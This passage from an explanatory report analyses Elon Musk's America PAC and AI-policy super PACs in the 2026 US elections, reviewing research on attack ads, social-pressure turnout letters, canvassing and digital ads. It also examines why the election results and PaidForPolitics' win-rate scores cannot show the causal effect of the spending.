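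| Aim | a Republican Congress | one national AI framework that overrides state laws | stronger AI safeguards | stricter AI rules and Democratic wins |
| Affiliates | no separate party arms | Think Big, American Mission, Building the Future, Build American AI | Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values, Public First Action | none announced |
| Total | $86.7 million in decided races | $37.6 million | about $24 million | $6.5 million |
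| Senate share | about 83% | about 13% | at least 1% | 38% |
| Attacks per dollar of support | about $3 in Senate races | about $0.28 | about $0.03 | attack campaigns only |
| Party balance | Republican side only | about half through each party's arms | both parties; mostly Democrats because of Bores | Democratic side only |

America PAC spent like a group that wants one party to control Congress. It spent only to help Republicans, concentrated on the Senate, where a few close races could decide the majority, and spent most in Texas, which Republicans had to hold. Leading the Future and Public First acted more like groups with a single policy goal. They looked for allies in both parties, and their largest fight was over which Democrat would hold a safe seat. Tomorrow Together combined the two approaches by using AI policy as an argument for electing Democrats.

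But party control can itself be a business goal. The majority party chairs the committees that can investigate companies and issue subpoenas, and a Senate majority can confirm or block nominees to head federal agencies. Musk has several federally regulated companies and a merger planned, and Democrats are promising investigations, so he could gain more from a friendly majority than from a few grateful members of Congress.

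xAI could have gained as well. A ban on state AI rules would have spared it the same varied requirements that Leading the Future's donors object to, and House Republicans had already passed one. But the Senate rejected that ban almost unanimously while Republicans controlled it. Electing more Republican senators was therefore an uncertain way to get the policy, and a donor who cared mainly about it would have had reason to support sympathetic candidates in primaries.

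The people in the two camps overlap somewhat. KION reported that Gober, the Texas Republican whom American Mission supported, had previously worked with Musk on America PAC. American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related spending in Texas's congressional races through mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober's ties to both groups are not evidence that they planned their spending together, and their money went to different contests. Musk's companies had much to gain from a Republican Congress, but most of those gains involved investigations, regulators and the merger, and would have mattered to him even if he had not owned an AI company.

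## Experiments on attack ads and turnout messages

Experiments suggest that attack ads in the last two months of a general election change very few people's choice of candidate. Canvassing and some kinds of mail do raise turnout, while digital ads have at most a slight effect on it. None of these experiments tested America PAC's material.

America PAC reportedly designed its September ads to raise turnout, so a finding that attacks don't change whom people vote for is not enough to show that the ads failed. Getting a supporter to the polls shifts the margin by one vote, half as much as winning over a voter from the other side.

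### Whether attacks win votes

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007), a meta-analysis, pooled 294 findings from 111 studies. Each study compared negative ads or campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones. The table gives average effects in standard deviations, which put different kinds of measurement on one scale. Positive numbers mean that attacks helped the attacker or raised turnout. The true average probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate.

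| Outcome | Findings | Average effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the target | 31 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Opinion of the attacker | 40 | −0.21 | 0.08 |
| Opinion of the attacker relative to the target | 10 | −0.13 | 0.27 |
| Intended vote | 27 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Actual vote | 16 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Intended turnout | 21 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Actual turnout | 36 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Attacks hurt the target's reputation, but they seem to hurt the attacker's at least as much, and their effect on votes is close to zero. Overall, the studies also don't support the common fear that negative campaigns lower turnout.

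These averages may hide a difference between partisans and independents that matters for America PAC. In nine studies, negative campaigns tended to raise turnout among partisans and lower it among independents. A group trying to mobilize Republicans would want that effect, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

Kalla and Broockman (2018) point out in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* that the meta-analysis is limited because it relies largely on laboratory and observational studies, and some of the campaigns were hypothetical.

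In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) describe 59 randomized experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign with 49 real ads and 34,000 people. In each one, some participants watched campaign ads and others watched a car insurance ad, and then everyone answered a short survey. On average, an ad moved opinion of its target by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.020. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero.

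Attack ads did about as well as promotional ones. They moved vote intention by 2.8 points more, but that difference could be due to chance (the standard error was 1.6), and they did very slightly worse on candidate favorability. The experiments therefore give little reason to spend three dollars on attacks for every dollar of promotion, and no strong reason not to. The paper's later *Errata* corrects eight errors without changing any conclusion.

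The experiments measured the effect of one or two extra ads immediately after viewing. They can't show whether the effects accumulate over hundreds of viewings, and they did not measure turnout.

Political professionals have long favored attacks anyway. Lau and colleagues cite figures showing that 83% of ads from the Democrats' House campaign committee and 89% from the Republicans' were negative in 2006. Those are ratios of about five to one and eight to one, well above America PAC's reported ratio.

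### Whether an outside group is a better attacker

If attacks damage the attacker, a candidate may gain by leaving them to someone else. In *Attacks without Consequence*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in which participants saw the same negative ad with different sponsors. Candidates did better when a party or an independent group sponsored the attack on their opponent than when they sponsored it themselves, particularly when the sponsor was a group. Dowling and Wichowsky conclude that this is most likely because many voters do not connect candidates with ads that parties and groups pay for.

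On this evidence, an America PAC ad against Talarico probably reduced goodwill toward Paxton less than the same ad from his own campaign would have. That is a reason for a PAC rather than the candidate to run attack ads, but it doesn't show whether the ads win votes.

Washington Monthly's *Are Attack Ads by Independent Groups More Effective* (2012) describes an experiment by Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov in which attacks by unknown groups were more effective on net than attacks by candidates. Participants saw ads about a fictitious race in a survey. Coppock and colleagues found no such advantage in real ads from 2016. Ads from political action committees moved vote intention by 2.3 points less than candidates' ads, with a standard error of 1.3.

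America PAC also doesn't fit neatly into the category of unknown groups. Its name doesn't identify Musk as its donor, but he is one of the most famous people in the country, and Talarico made an issue of his money. Voters who knew about the connection may have reacted differently from the participants in these experiments.

### Persuasion close to election day

The best evidence on persuasion comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts and later compare them with those it doesn't. Kalla and Broockman analyzed 49 of these, including nine new studies of a national canvassing operation.

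Kalla and Broockman estimate that conversations at the door or by phone within two months of a general election raised support for the favored candidate by 0.58 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.50 to 1.66. For mail, television, online ads and leaflets in the same period, the estimate is 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.83. They conclude that the best guess for both effects is zero, though they had less evidence on television and online ads.

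Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized Facebook and Instagram ads across Florida precincts in the 2018 midterm and found a very small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

Campaigns can persuade people earlier in the year, but the effect seems to wear off. Kalla and Broockman compare three experiments that varied the timing. The table shows the change in support in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

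| Experiment | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail in state legislative races | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
| Television ads for Rick Perry | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by autumn voters have already heard the arguments they care about, and most of them choose based on the party label beside each name.

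America PAC did almost all its campaigning after September 3, in the last two months before the election, when persuasion rarely works. Its reported August spending was less than 1% of its eventual total for decided races.

Persuasion does seem to work late in a campaign when a candidate holds unusually unpopular positions and opponents invest heavily in finding the voters who would change sides over them. America PAC's September ads accused Democrats of holding unpopular positions, but the group was not reported to be looking for Democrats who might switch.

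False claims, such as the one about publicly funded surgery, also carry the risk that a fact-check will weaken the ad. *What the research shows*, an overview by the Polarization Research Lab, cites research in which fact-checking effectively countered negative ads that used misinformation. But voters have to see the correction, and few people who saw America PAC's ads are likely to have read the newsletter that checked them.

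Persuasion is easier in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. In one of Kalla and Broockman's experiments, canvassing before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary raised support for the endorsed candidate by about 11 points. The AI-policy super PACs spent most of their money on primaries, so their advertising had a better chance of changing votes.

### Digital attack ads and turnout

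The closest test of America PAC's digital strategy is a 2020 campaign against Trump by Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit. Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which ran on Facebook, Instagram and the advertising network Outbrain. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen et al., 2023) compared the voting records of 1,711,547 people whom Acronym targeted with those of 287,735 similar people whom it deliberately left out.

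The people Acronym reached received an average of 754 ads each. The early ads mostly attacked Trump, and the later ones mixed attacks with praise for Biden. Turnout was 54.6% in both groups. After statistical adjustment, the estimated effect was −0.06 percentage points (interval −0.30 to 0.17), so the campaign had no noticeable effect on turnout overall.

The average effect combined slightly different results for the two sides. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Biden (standard error 0.2) and fell by 0.3 points among people who leaned toward Trump (standard error 0.3). The 0.7-point gap is only just statistically significant, and the researchers chose to divide voters this way after seeing early voting data. Errata to the experiment correct five details and leave its conclusions unchanged.

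If the pattern holds for Republican ads, attacks on Democrats would slightly raise turnout among Republican leaners and perhaps lower it among Democratic leaners. The study did not measure vote choice, so it can't show whether the ads persuaded anyone.

Other research on digital ads is similarly discouraging. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) notes that some studies of social media campaigns found small positive effects on turnout, but more often they found none. Its own three experiments found no effect on registration, which is relevant to America PAC's August registration ads.

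### The digital estimate in votes

America PAC spent $8.8 million on digital media and texting by about mid-October, almost exactly what Acronym spent in 2020. Acronym's budget covered about 3.3 million eligible voters, of whom Facebook could match about 60% to an account. Suppose that America PAC aimed its ads at 3.3 million Republican-leaning voters and had the same effect on them as Acronym had on Biden leaners, 0.4 percentage points:

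3,300,000 × 0.004 = 13,200 additional votes

The standard error of 0.2 points gives a range from nearly zero to about 26,000 extra votes. At the central estimate, each extra vote would have cost about $670. If America PAC divided its digital money among races in the same proportions as its spending on candidates, 55% of the extra votes, or about 7,300, would have been in Texas.

The true number could be lower, because America PAC's campaign lasted about three months instead of eight. It could also be higher, because many of America PAC's ads directly told Republicans to vote, while Acronym was trying to persuade people. A midterm also leaves more habitual non-voters to mobilize than a presidential election does.

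The audiences differed too. Acronym targeted people in the middle of the political range, and the study covers only those aged 18 to 55. America PAC wanted to reach conservatives who usually skip midterms. Aggarwal and colleagues expect similarly small effects on committed partisans, but call this speculation.

### Letters that tell the neighbors

America PAC's Michigan ads, which warned people that their neighbors would know if they had not voted, resemble one of the most effective turnout messages that researchers have tested. Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, ran their experiment in the same state before the August 2006 primary. Of 180,002 households, about 100,000 received nothing and the rest were divided equally among four letters:

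- The first reminded people that voting is a civic duty.
- The second told them that researchers would check public records to see whether they voted.
- The "Self" letter listed which members of the household had voted in two recent elections.
- The "Neighbors" letter listed the household's record and those of people living nearby.

The Self and Neighbors letters also promised an updated list after the election. *Social Pressure and Voting* (Rogers, Green and colleagues, 2017) reports that turnout rose with the amount of pressure. Among people who received no letter, 29.7% voted. The Self letter raised turnout by 4.8 points to 34.5%, and the Neighbors letter raised it by 8.1 points to 37.8%. The margin of error on the 8.1-point increase is about 0.7 points, even when each household is counted as a single voter, which overstates the uncertainty. The average piece of nonpartisan mail has less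 than a tenth of the effect of either letter.

Gerber and colleagues explain the result with a standard model in which a person votes if *pB* + *D* > *C*. Here *p* is the chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit of the preferred candidate winning, *D* is the satisfaction of voting and *C* is the cost in time and effort. Since *p* is tiny, the decision depends mostly on *D* and *C*. They then divide *D* into parts:

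*D* = *β*₁*I* + *απ* + *β*₃*πI*

*I* is the private satisfaction of doing one's duty, *π* is the perceived chance that others will find out whether one voted, and *α* is how much their opinion matters. If *β*₃ is negative, publicity undermines the sense of duty, and a heavy-handed message could reduce turnout. In Michigan, the net effect of publicity was strongly positive.

The letter worked by making *π* credible. It named real people, gave their correct voting records and promised to do so again. America PAC's ad only asserted that the neighbors would know, with no list to support the claim, so someone who doubts it has little reason to change plans. Rogers and colleagues note that researchers have reworded the Self letter without weakening it, as long as it still presents the voting records.

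An online ad is also easier to miss. In Aggarwal and colleagues' experiment, only 53% of videos played for at least two seconds while mostly visible on the screen. America PAC may have used voting records to choose its audience, but that would not have shown viewers the records.

The size of the Michigan effect may not carry over either, because few people vote in an August primary, which leaves many who could be mobilized. Rogers and colleagues tested similar letters in Wisconsin's 2012 recall election for Governor Scott Walker, where about 65% of the control group voted. The effects were smaller but still substantial, especially among people who seldom voted.

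The Wisconsin study also tested partisan wording. Half of the letters appealed to civic duty, and the other half opened with "Scott Walker won in 2010 because too many people stayed home!" Both versions worked about equally well, so an America PAC message about stopping El-Sayed could probably work in a letter that included real voting records. All the Wisconsin recipients were likely Democratic supporters, but the Michigan sample excluded most households expected to vote in the Democratic primary, so the method does not seem to depend on party.

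Many recipients dislike these letters. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports that many Michigan households called the number on the mailing and asked to be taken off the list. Green and Gerber advised campaigns against the tactic in 2008, but political groups used it anyway. Americans for Limited Government, a conservative organization, sent millions of such letters before the 2012 election.

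### Canvassing and whole campaigns

America PAC relied most on canvassing, which has a better record of raising turnout than of persuading voters. Kalla and Broockman tested turnout canvassing in North Carolina before the 2016 general election and found that it raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points. That was 43% more than earlier research would have predicted, so a typical operation might achieve about 1.4 points. Gerber and colleagues concluded from older studies that canvassing was as effective as the Neighbors letter. Their conclusion implies a much larger effect in some elections.

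In Kalla and Broockman's persuasion experiments, conversations about the candidates did not measurably raise turnout among people who already supported the candidate the canvassers favored, although the experiments could have missed a small effect. So a canvasser who mostly criticizes the Democrat may bring out fewer Republicans than one who focuses on getting them to vote.

At 2 points per conversation, canvassing would produce votes more cheaply than the digital ads in the calculation above if each conversation cost less than about $13. At 1.4 points, the limit would be about $9. America PAC's FEC reports list its canvassing spending but not the number of conversations, so they don't show whether its cost per conversation was below either limit.

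Small effects from single contacts can also add up. Enos and Fowler (2015) estimate that the 2012 presidential campaign as a whole raised turnout by 7 to 8 points in the most heavily targeted states, and by more than 10 points among the most targeted groups. Their estimate does not come from a randomized experiment, and it combines the work of both parties, whose effects on the vote margin partly cancel out. America PAC paid for about 15% of Republican-side outside spending in Texas, its largest race, so even if turnout rose that much there, most of the increase would have come from other groups and the campaigns themselves.

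## What the November results can and cannot show

Democrats won every Senate race America PAC reported spending on in August, as well as Kansas, which the group may have entered later. Nearly all its money therefore backed losing candidates, and its ads and canvassing did not win enough votes to elect them. But the results don't show whether the campaign gained votes, lost votes or made no difference, because Republicans lost almost every close race.

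### Results in the targeted races

| State | Winner | Party that held the seat | Outlook before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | James Talarico | Republican | tossup, with Talarico ahead in the polling average |
| Ohio | Sherrod Brown | Republican | tossup |
| Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed | Democratic | tossup |
| Iowa | Josh Turek | Republican | tossup or leaning Republican |
| Maine | Troy Jackson | Republican | tossup or leaning Democratic |
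| Alaska | Mary Peltola | Republican | tossup or leaning Democratic |
| Kansas | Adam Hamilton | Republican | forecasters split between the parties |
| New Hampshire | Chris Pappas | Democratic | outside Newsweek's seven tossups |

Some of these races were very close. In the latest counts, Peltola has 50.14% of the vote, Turek 50.51% and Hamilton 51.18%. Their opponents split the rest, so the Republicans lost by at least 0.3, 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points.

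Talarico's win was less surprising than Texas's history would suggest. No Democrat had won a Senate race there since 1988, but he had led the polling average for months (Birenbaum and Guo, 2026, *James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns*).

Democrats won all seven races that Newsweek rated tossups. If each had been an independent coin toss, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128. A national swing that affected every race is a much better explanation. Democrats took nine Senate seats from Republicans and will have 56, including two independents who caucus with them. Greenwood reports that they also won their largest House majority since 1990.

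Republicans also lost Senate seats in North Carolina, South Carolina and Mississippi, which were not among America PAC's known targets. According to PaidForPolitics, outside groups spent $18.1 million on the House and Senate general elections in Mississippi and $517.1 million on those in Texas. Republicans lost a Senate seat in both states.

### How the 1% figure works

PaidForPolitics calculates that $640,000 of America PAC's $86.7 million in 42 decided races was on the winning side, or 0.7%, which the site rounds to 1%. It uses FEC filings through November 13 and counts two kinds of spending as successful: money for the winner and money against the loser. As a formula, a group's score is

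score = Σ *s*ᵢ*w*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is everything the group spent to help its side in race *i*, and *w*ᵢ is 1 if that side won and 0 if it lost.

For a group that helps only one party, the support and oppose labels don't affect this score. All of America PAC's $47.3 million in Texas counts as money spent on the losing side, and it would still count that way if most of it had gone to supporting Ken Paxton instead of attacking Talarico. The score therefore cannot show whether spending three dollars on attacks for each dollar of support was a good choice.

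A group's score depends heavily on which elections the site counts. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* shows that MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, spent about $1.7 million on a House race in Tennessee's 7th district, which its candidate won. The scorecard lists only $505,000 in successful spending for the group, so it must leave that race out. Including it would raise the group's score from 1% to about 5%.

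America PAC's low score fits the other evidence about its spending. At least 83% of its money went to the seven tossup Senate races, all of which Democrats won. The group averaged roughly $430,000 on each of its other races, so $640,000 would pay for one or two average races or several cheaper ones.

The FEC data support that average. America PAC's October 5 report listed running totals of about $300,000 per House district with a month of campaigning left, though one filing cannot confirm the total for 42 races.

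Wired made a similar calculation for Musk's donations the day after the election. More than 99% of the money it could trace to decided races went to races his side lost, according to Political Wire's *Voters Set $400 Million of Elon Musk’s Money On Fire* (2026). Wired's figure covers more than America PAC, but Texas dominates both calculations, so it is not surprising that they agree.

### Groups with different tactics

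Other large Republican groups did almost as badly. The Senate Leadership Fund had 3% of its money on the winning side, and the Congressional Leadership Fund, its counterpart for House races, had 4%. The Senate fund's figure excludes the money it passed to Texas PAC, which had nothing on the winning side. Together, the Senate fund and Texas PAC had just under 2%.

These groups had different mixes of attacks and support. The table compares several whose mix is known, including two on the Democratic side.

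| Group | Side | Attacks per dollar of support | Money on the winning side | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America PAC | Republican | about $3 in Senate races | $0.6 million of $86.7 million | 1% |
| MAGA Inc. | Republican | $3.60 | $0.5 million of $41.3 million | 1% |
| Texas PAC | Republican | $1.60 | $0 of $181.9 million | 0% |
| AFP Action | Republican | $0.80 | $1.8 million of $91.4 million | 2% |
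| Lower Costs Now | Democratic | $0.90 | $76.9 million of $77.7 million | 99% |
| Lone Star Rising PAC | Democratic | $6.90 | $35.7 million of $35.7 million | 100% |

The best comparison is in Texas, where America PAC and Lone Star Rising backed opposite sides. Both spent about $7 on attacks for every $1 on support, but only one group's side won.

A group's party predicts its score far better than its tactics do. AFP Action relied less on attacks but still scored only 2%. Lower Costs Now, which mostly supported Democrats, had a similar balance and scored 99%. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Lower Costs Now?* shows that it spent $40.0 million for candidates and $37.7 million against them. Stan reported that the Republicans whom the AI-policy super PACs supported in the closest races mostly lost too.

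### Why the scores moved together

A national swing can overwhelm the effect of advertising. Suppose a group spends equally on ten races, and its candidates' expected margins run from −4.5 to +4.5 points, one point apart. It expects to win five. If a national swing then takes five points off every margin, even its strongest candidate loses by half a point, and the group's win rate is zero instead of the expected 50%.

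If the group's ads had added one point to the margin in every race, that would be a strong effect for late advertising, but it would save only one candidate and raise the score to 10%. An observer who expected a score of 50% would probably call the ads a failure, even though they improved the margin in all ten races.

Outside groups choose close races because a few votes can change the outcome there. PaidForPolitics counts $491.2 million in general-election spending on House and Senate races in Ohio and $378.9 million in Michigan, but only $12.8 million in Alabama and $8.3 million in Louisiana. Republicans won the Senate races in Alabama and Louisiana, so a group that had spent all its money against the Democrats in those two races would have had a perfect record, probably without changing either result.

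Groups also spend more when their candidate is in trouble, as Republicans did with Paxton. Heavy spending is therefore associated with defeat even if the money helps, so a simple comparison of spending and results will make the money look less effective than it was.

The side with more outside money won 230 of the 332 decided races between two candidates, or 69%. This does not by itself show that money wins races, because donors also like to support probable winners, particularly in safe seats. Only 44% of the $3.2 billion in general-election spending backed winners.

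A few very expensive races explain much of the difference. According to PaidForPolitics' *Outside money in the 2026 elections*, Republicans had 74% of the outside money in the Texas Senate race, 65% in Michigan and 62% in Ohio, and lost all three. In Iowa, the Democratic side had slightly more money and won. In all other races combined, about half of the outside spending backed winners.

Bigger spenders also lost in primaries, where a swing between the parties cannot be the reason. Haley Stevens and her allies spent $52 million on television and radio in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, ten times as much as El-Sayed's side, and he won by 48.5% to 47.5%. Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026) quotes a strategist who concluded that outspent winners "got more voter for their dollar." But votes per dollar don't measure the effect of the spending. Many of El-Sayed's supporters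 would have voted for him without seeing an ad, and Stevens might have lost by more if her side had spent less.

Neither the 2024 election nor the 2026 election alone shows what Musk's money achieved. In 2024, America PAC canvassed for Trump, and he won. In 2026, Musk gave nearly $200 million more than in the 2024 campaign, according to Political Wire, and his candidates lost.

### What a causal estimate would need

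The effect of America PAC's campaign on Paxton's race is the difference between his actual margin and the margin he would have had without it. His defeat does not show whether the campaign hurt him or helped him by less than he needed.

Estimating *e* requires comparing places or voters the campaign reached with similar ones it did not. Whole states make poor comparisons. Republicans won the Senate races in Alabama, Kentucky and Louisiana, so America PAC cannot have spent more than $640,000 on them combined. The table compares the Republican share of the vote in these states with that in three tossups. The upper limits on that share assume that everyone who did not vote for the Democratic winner voted Republican.

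| State | 2020 | 2026 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 60.1% | 54.7% | 5.4 |
| Kentucky | 57.8% | 55.0% | 2.8 |
| Louisiana | 59.3% | 50.9% | 8.4 |
| Alaska | 53.9% | at most 49.9% | at least 4.0 |
| Iowa | 51.7% | at most 49.5% | at least 2.2 |
| Kansas | 53.2% | at most 48.8% | at least 4.4 |

Even among the states where America PAC spent little or nothing, the Republican decline ranged from about 3 to 8 points, so its campaign could have moved the vote by a point or two in either direction without a noticeable effect on the results. The candidates and other groups' spending also differed between states.

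Smaller areas would give a better comparison. Researchers could match precincts or counties where America PAC canvassed or advertised with others that had similar voting histories but where it did neither, then compare how their results changed between elections. This works only if the two sets of places would have changed by the same amount without the PAC's work. Campaigns don't choose places at random, so researchers would need to check whether the two sets had moved together in earlier elections. They would also need the PAC's own records, since the FEC reports don't show where in a state it worked.

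A randomized trial like the one of Acronym's ads would largely avoid the problem of selection, but America PAC would have had to leave a random part of its contact list alone. When turnout is around 50%, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* ≈ 4/*d*²

where *d* is the difference in turnout, written as a proportion. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a 2-point effect, *d* is 0.02 and each group needs about 10,000 people. For the 0.4-point effect that Acronym's ads may have had on Biden leaners, each needs about 250,000.

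Canvassing trials must also allow for people who do not answer the door. If canvassers speak to a quarter of the people on their list, a 2-point effect on those people becomes a half-point difference between the full groups, and the trial needs about 160,000 people in each group to detect it. Comparing only those who answered with everyone else would be misleading, because people who open the door may be more likely to vote anyway.

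If the group did not randomize whom it contacted, its contact lists could still be useful. Campaigns often score voters and contact those above a cutoff. Voters just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, so a jump in turnout there would be good evidence that contact raised turnout. That evidence would apply only to voters near the cutoff, who may not be the ones who respond most.

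None of these turnout comparisons would show whether attacks changed anyone's choice of candidate, because the ballot is secret. Measuring that would require surveys of both groups or precinct results from a trial that randomized whole precincts. To test the three-to-one ratio, America PAC would have needed to send attacks to some voters and positive messages to others at the same cost. A trial that compared its whole campaign with no campaign could not separate the effect of the attack ads from that of the canvassing.

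Even a well-run voter experiment would miss the effects of America PAC's spending on other donors and on the opposing campaign. Mesa reports that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman directed $16.5 million to backing Talarico, which The New York Times took as a sign of a feud with Musk. If Musk's spending prompted some of that money, the resulting help to Talarico would reach voters in both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the groups would not measure it.

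### Accounts published since the election

As of early December, no researcher appears to have published an estimate of the causal effect of America PAC's 2026 campaign. The group does not seem to have released results from its own tests or said publicly which of its methods worked. News coverage has mostly judged the spending by who won.

*‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) groups Musk's loss in Texas with the defeats of two other billionaires, Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, who ran for office themselves. Mesa's headline calls Musk's donations wasted. Both judgments are fair if the aim was to win these elections, but they don't show that the money had no effect on the vote.

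Musk first responded by joking on X that his "election-interfering space lasers didn't work this time." He later suggested that Republicans might have done much worse without his money, which is possible, but he offered no comparison to support it.

Democrats thought Musk himself would be a burden to the candidates he funded. Mesa reports that in September they planned to make him a target in close races. Talarico's campaign had not originally planned to run against Musk, but it later ran ads warning about him buying the state, and in the final days Talarico told voters that Musk wanted Texas's land, water and tax dollars. Many voters still admired Musk as an entrepreneur, so the attack could have failed with some of them. Talarico's victory over Paxton does not settle whether the attack on Musk helped or whether America PAC's attacks failed.
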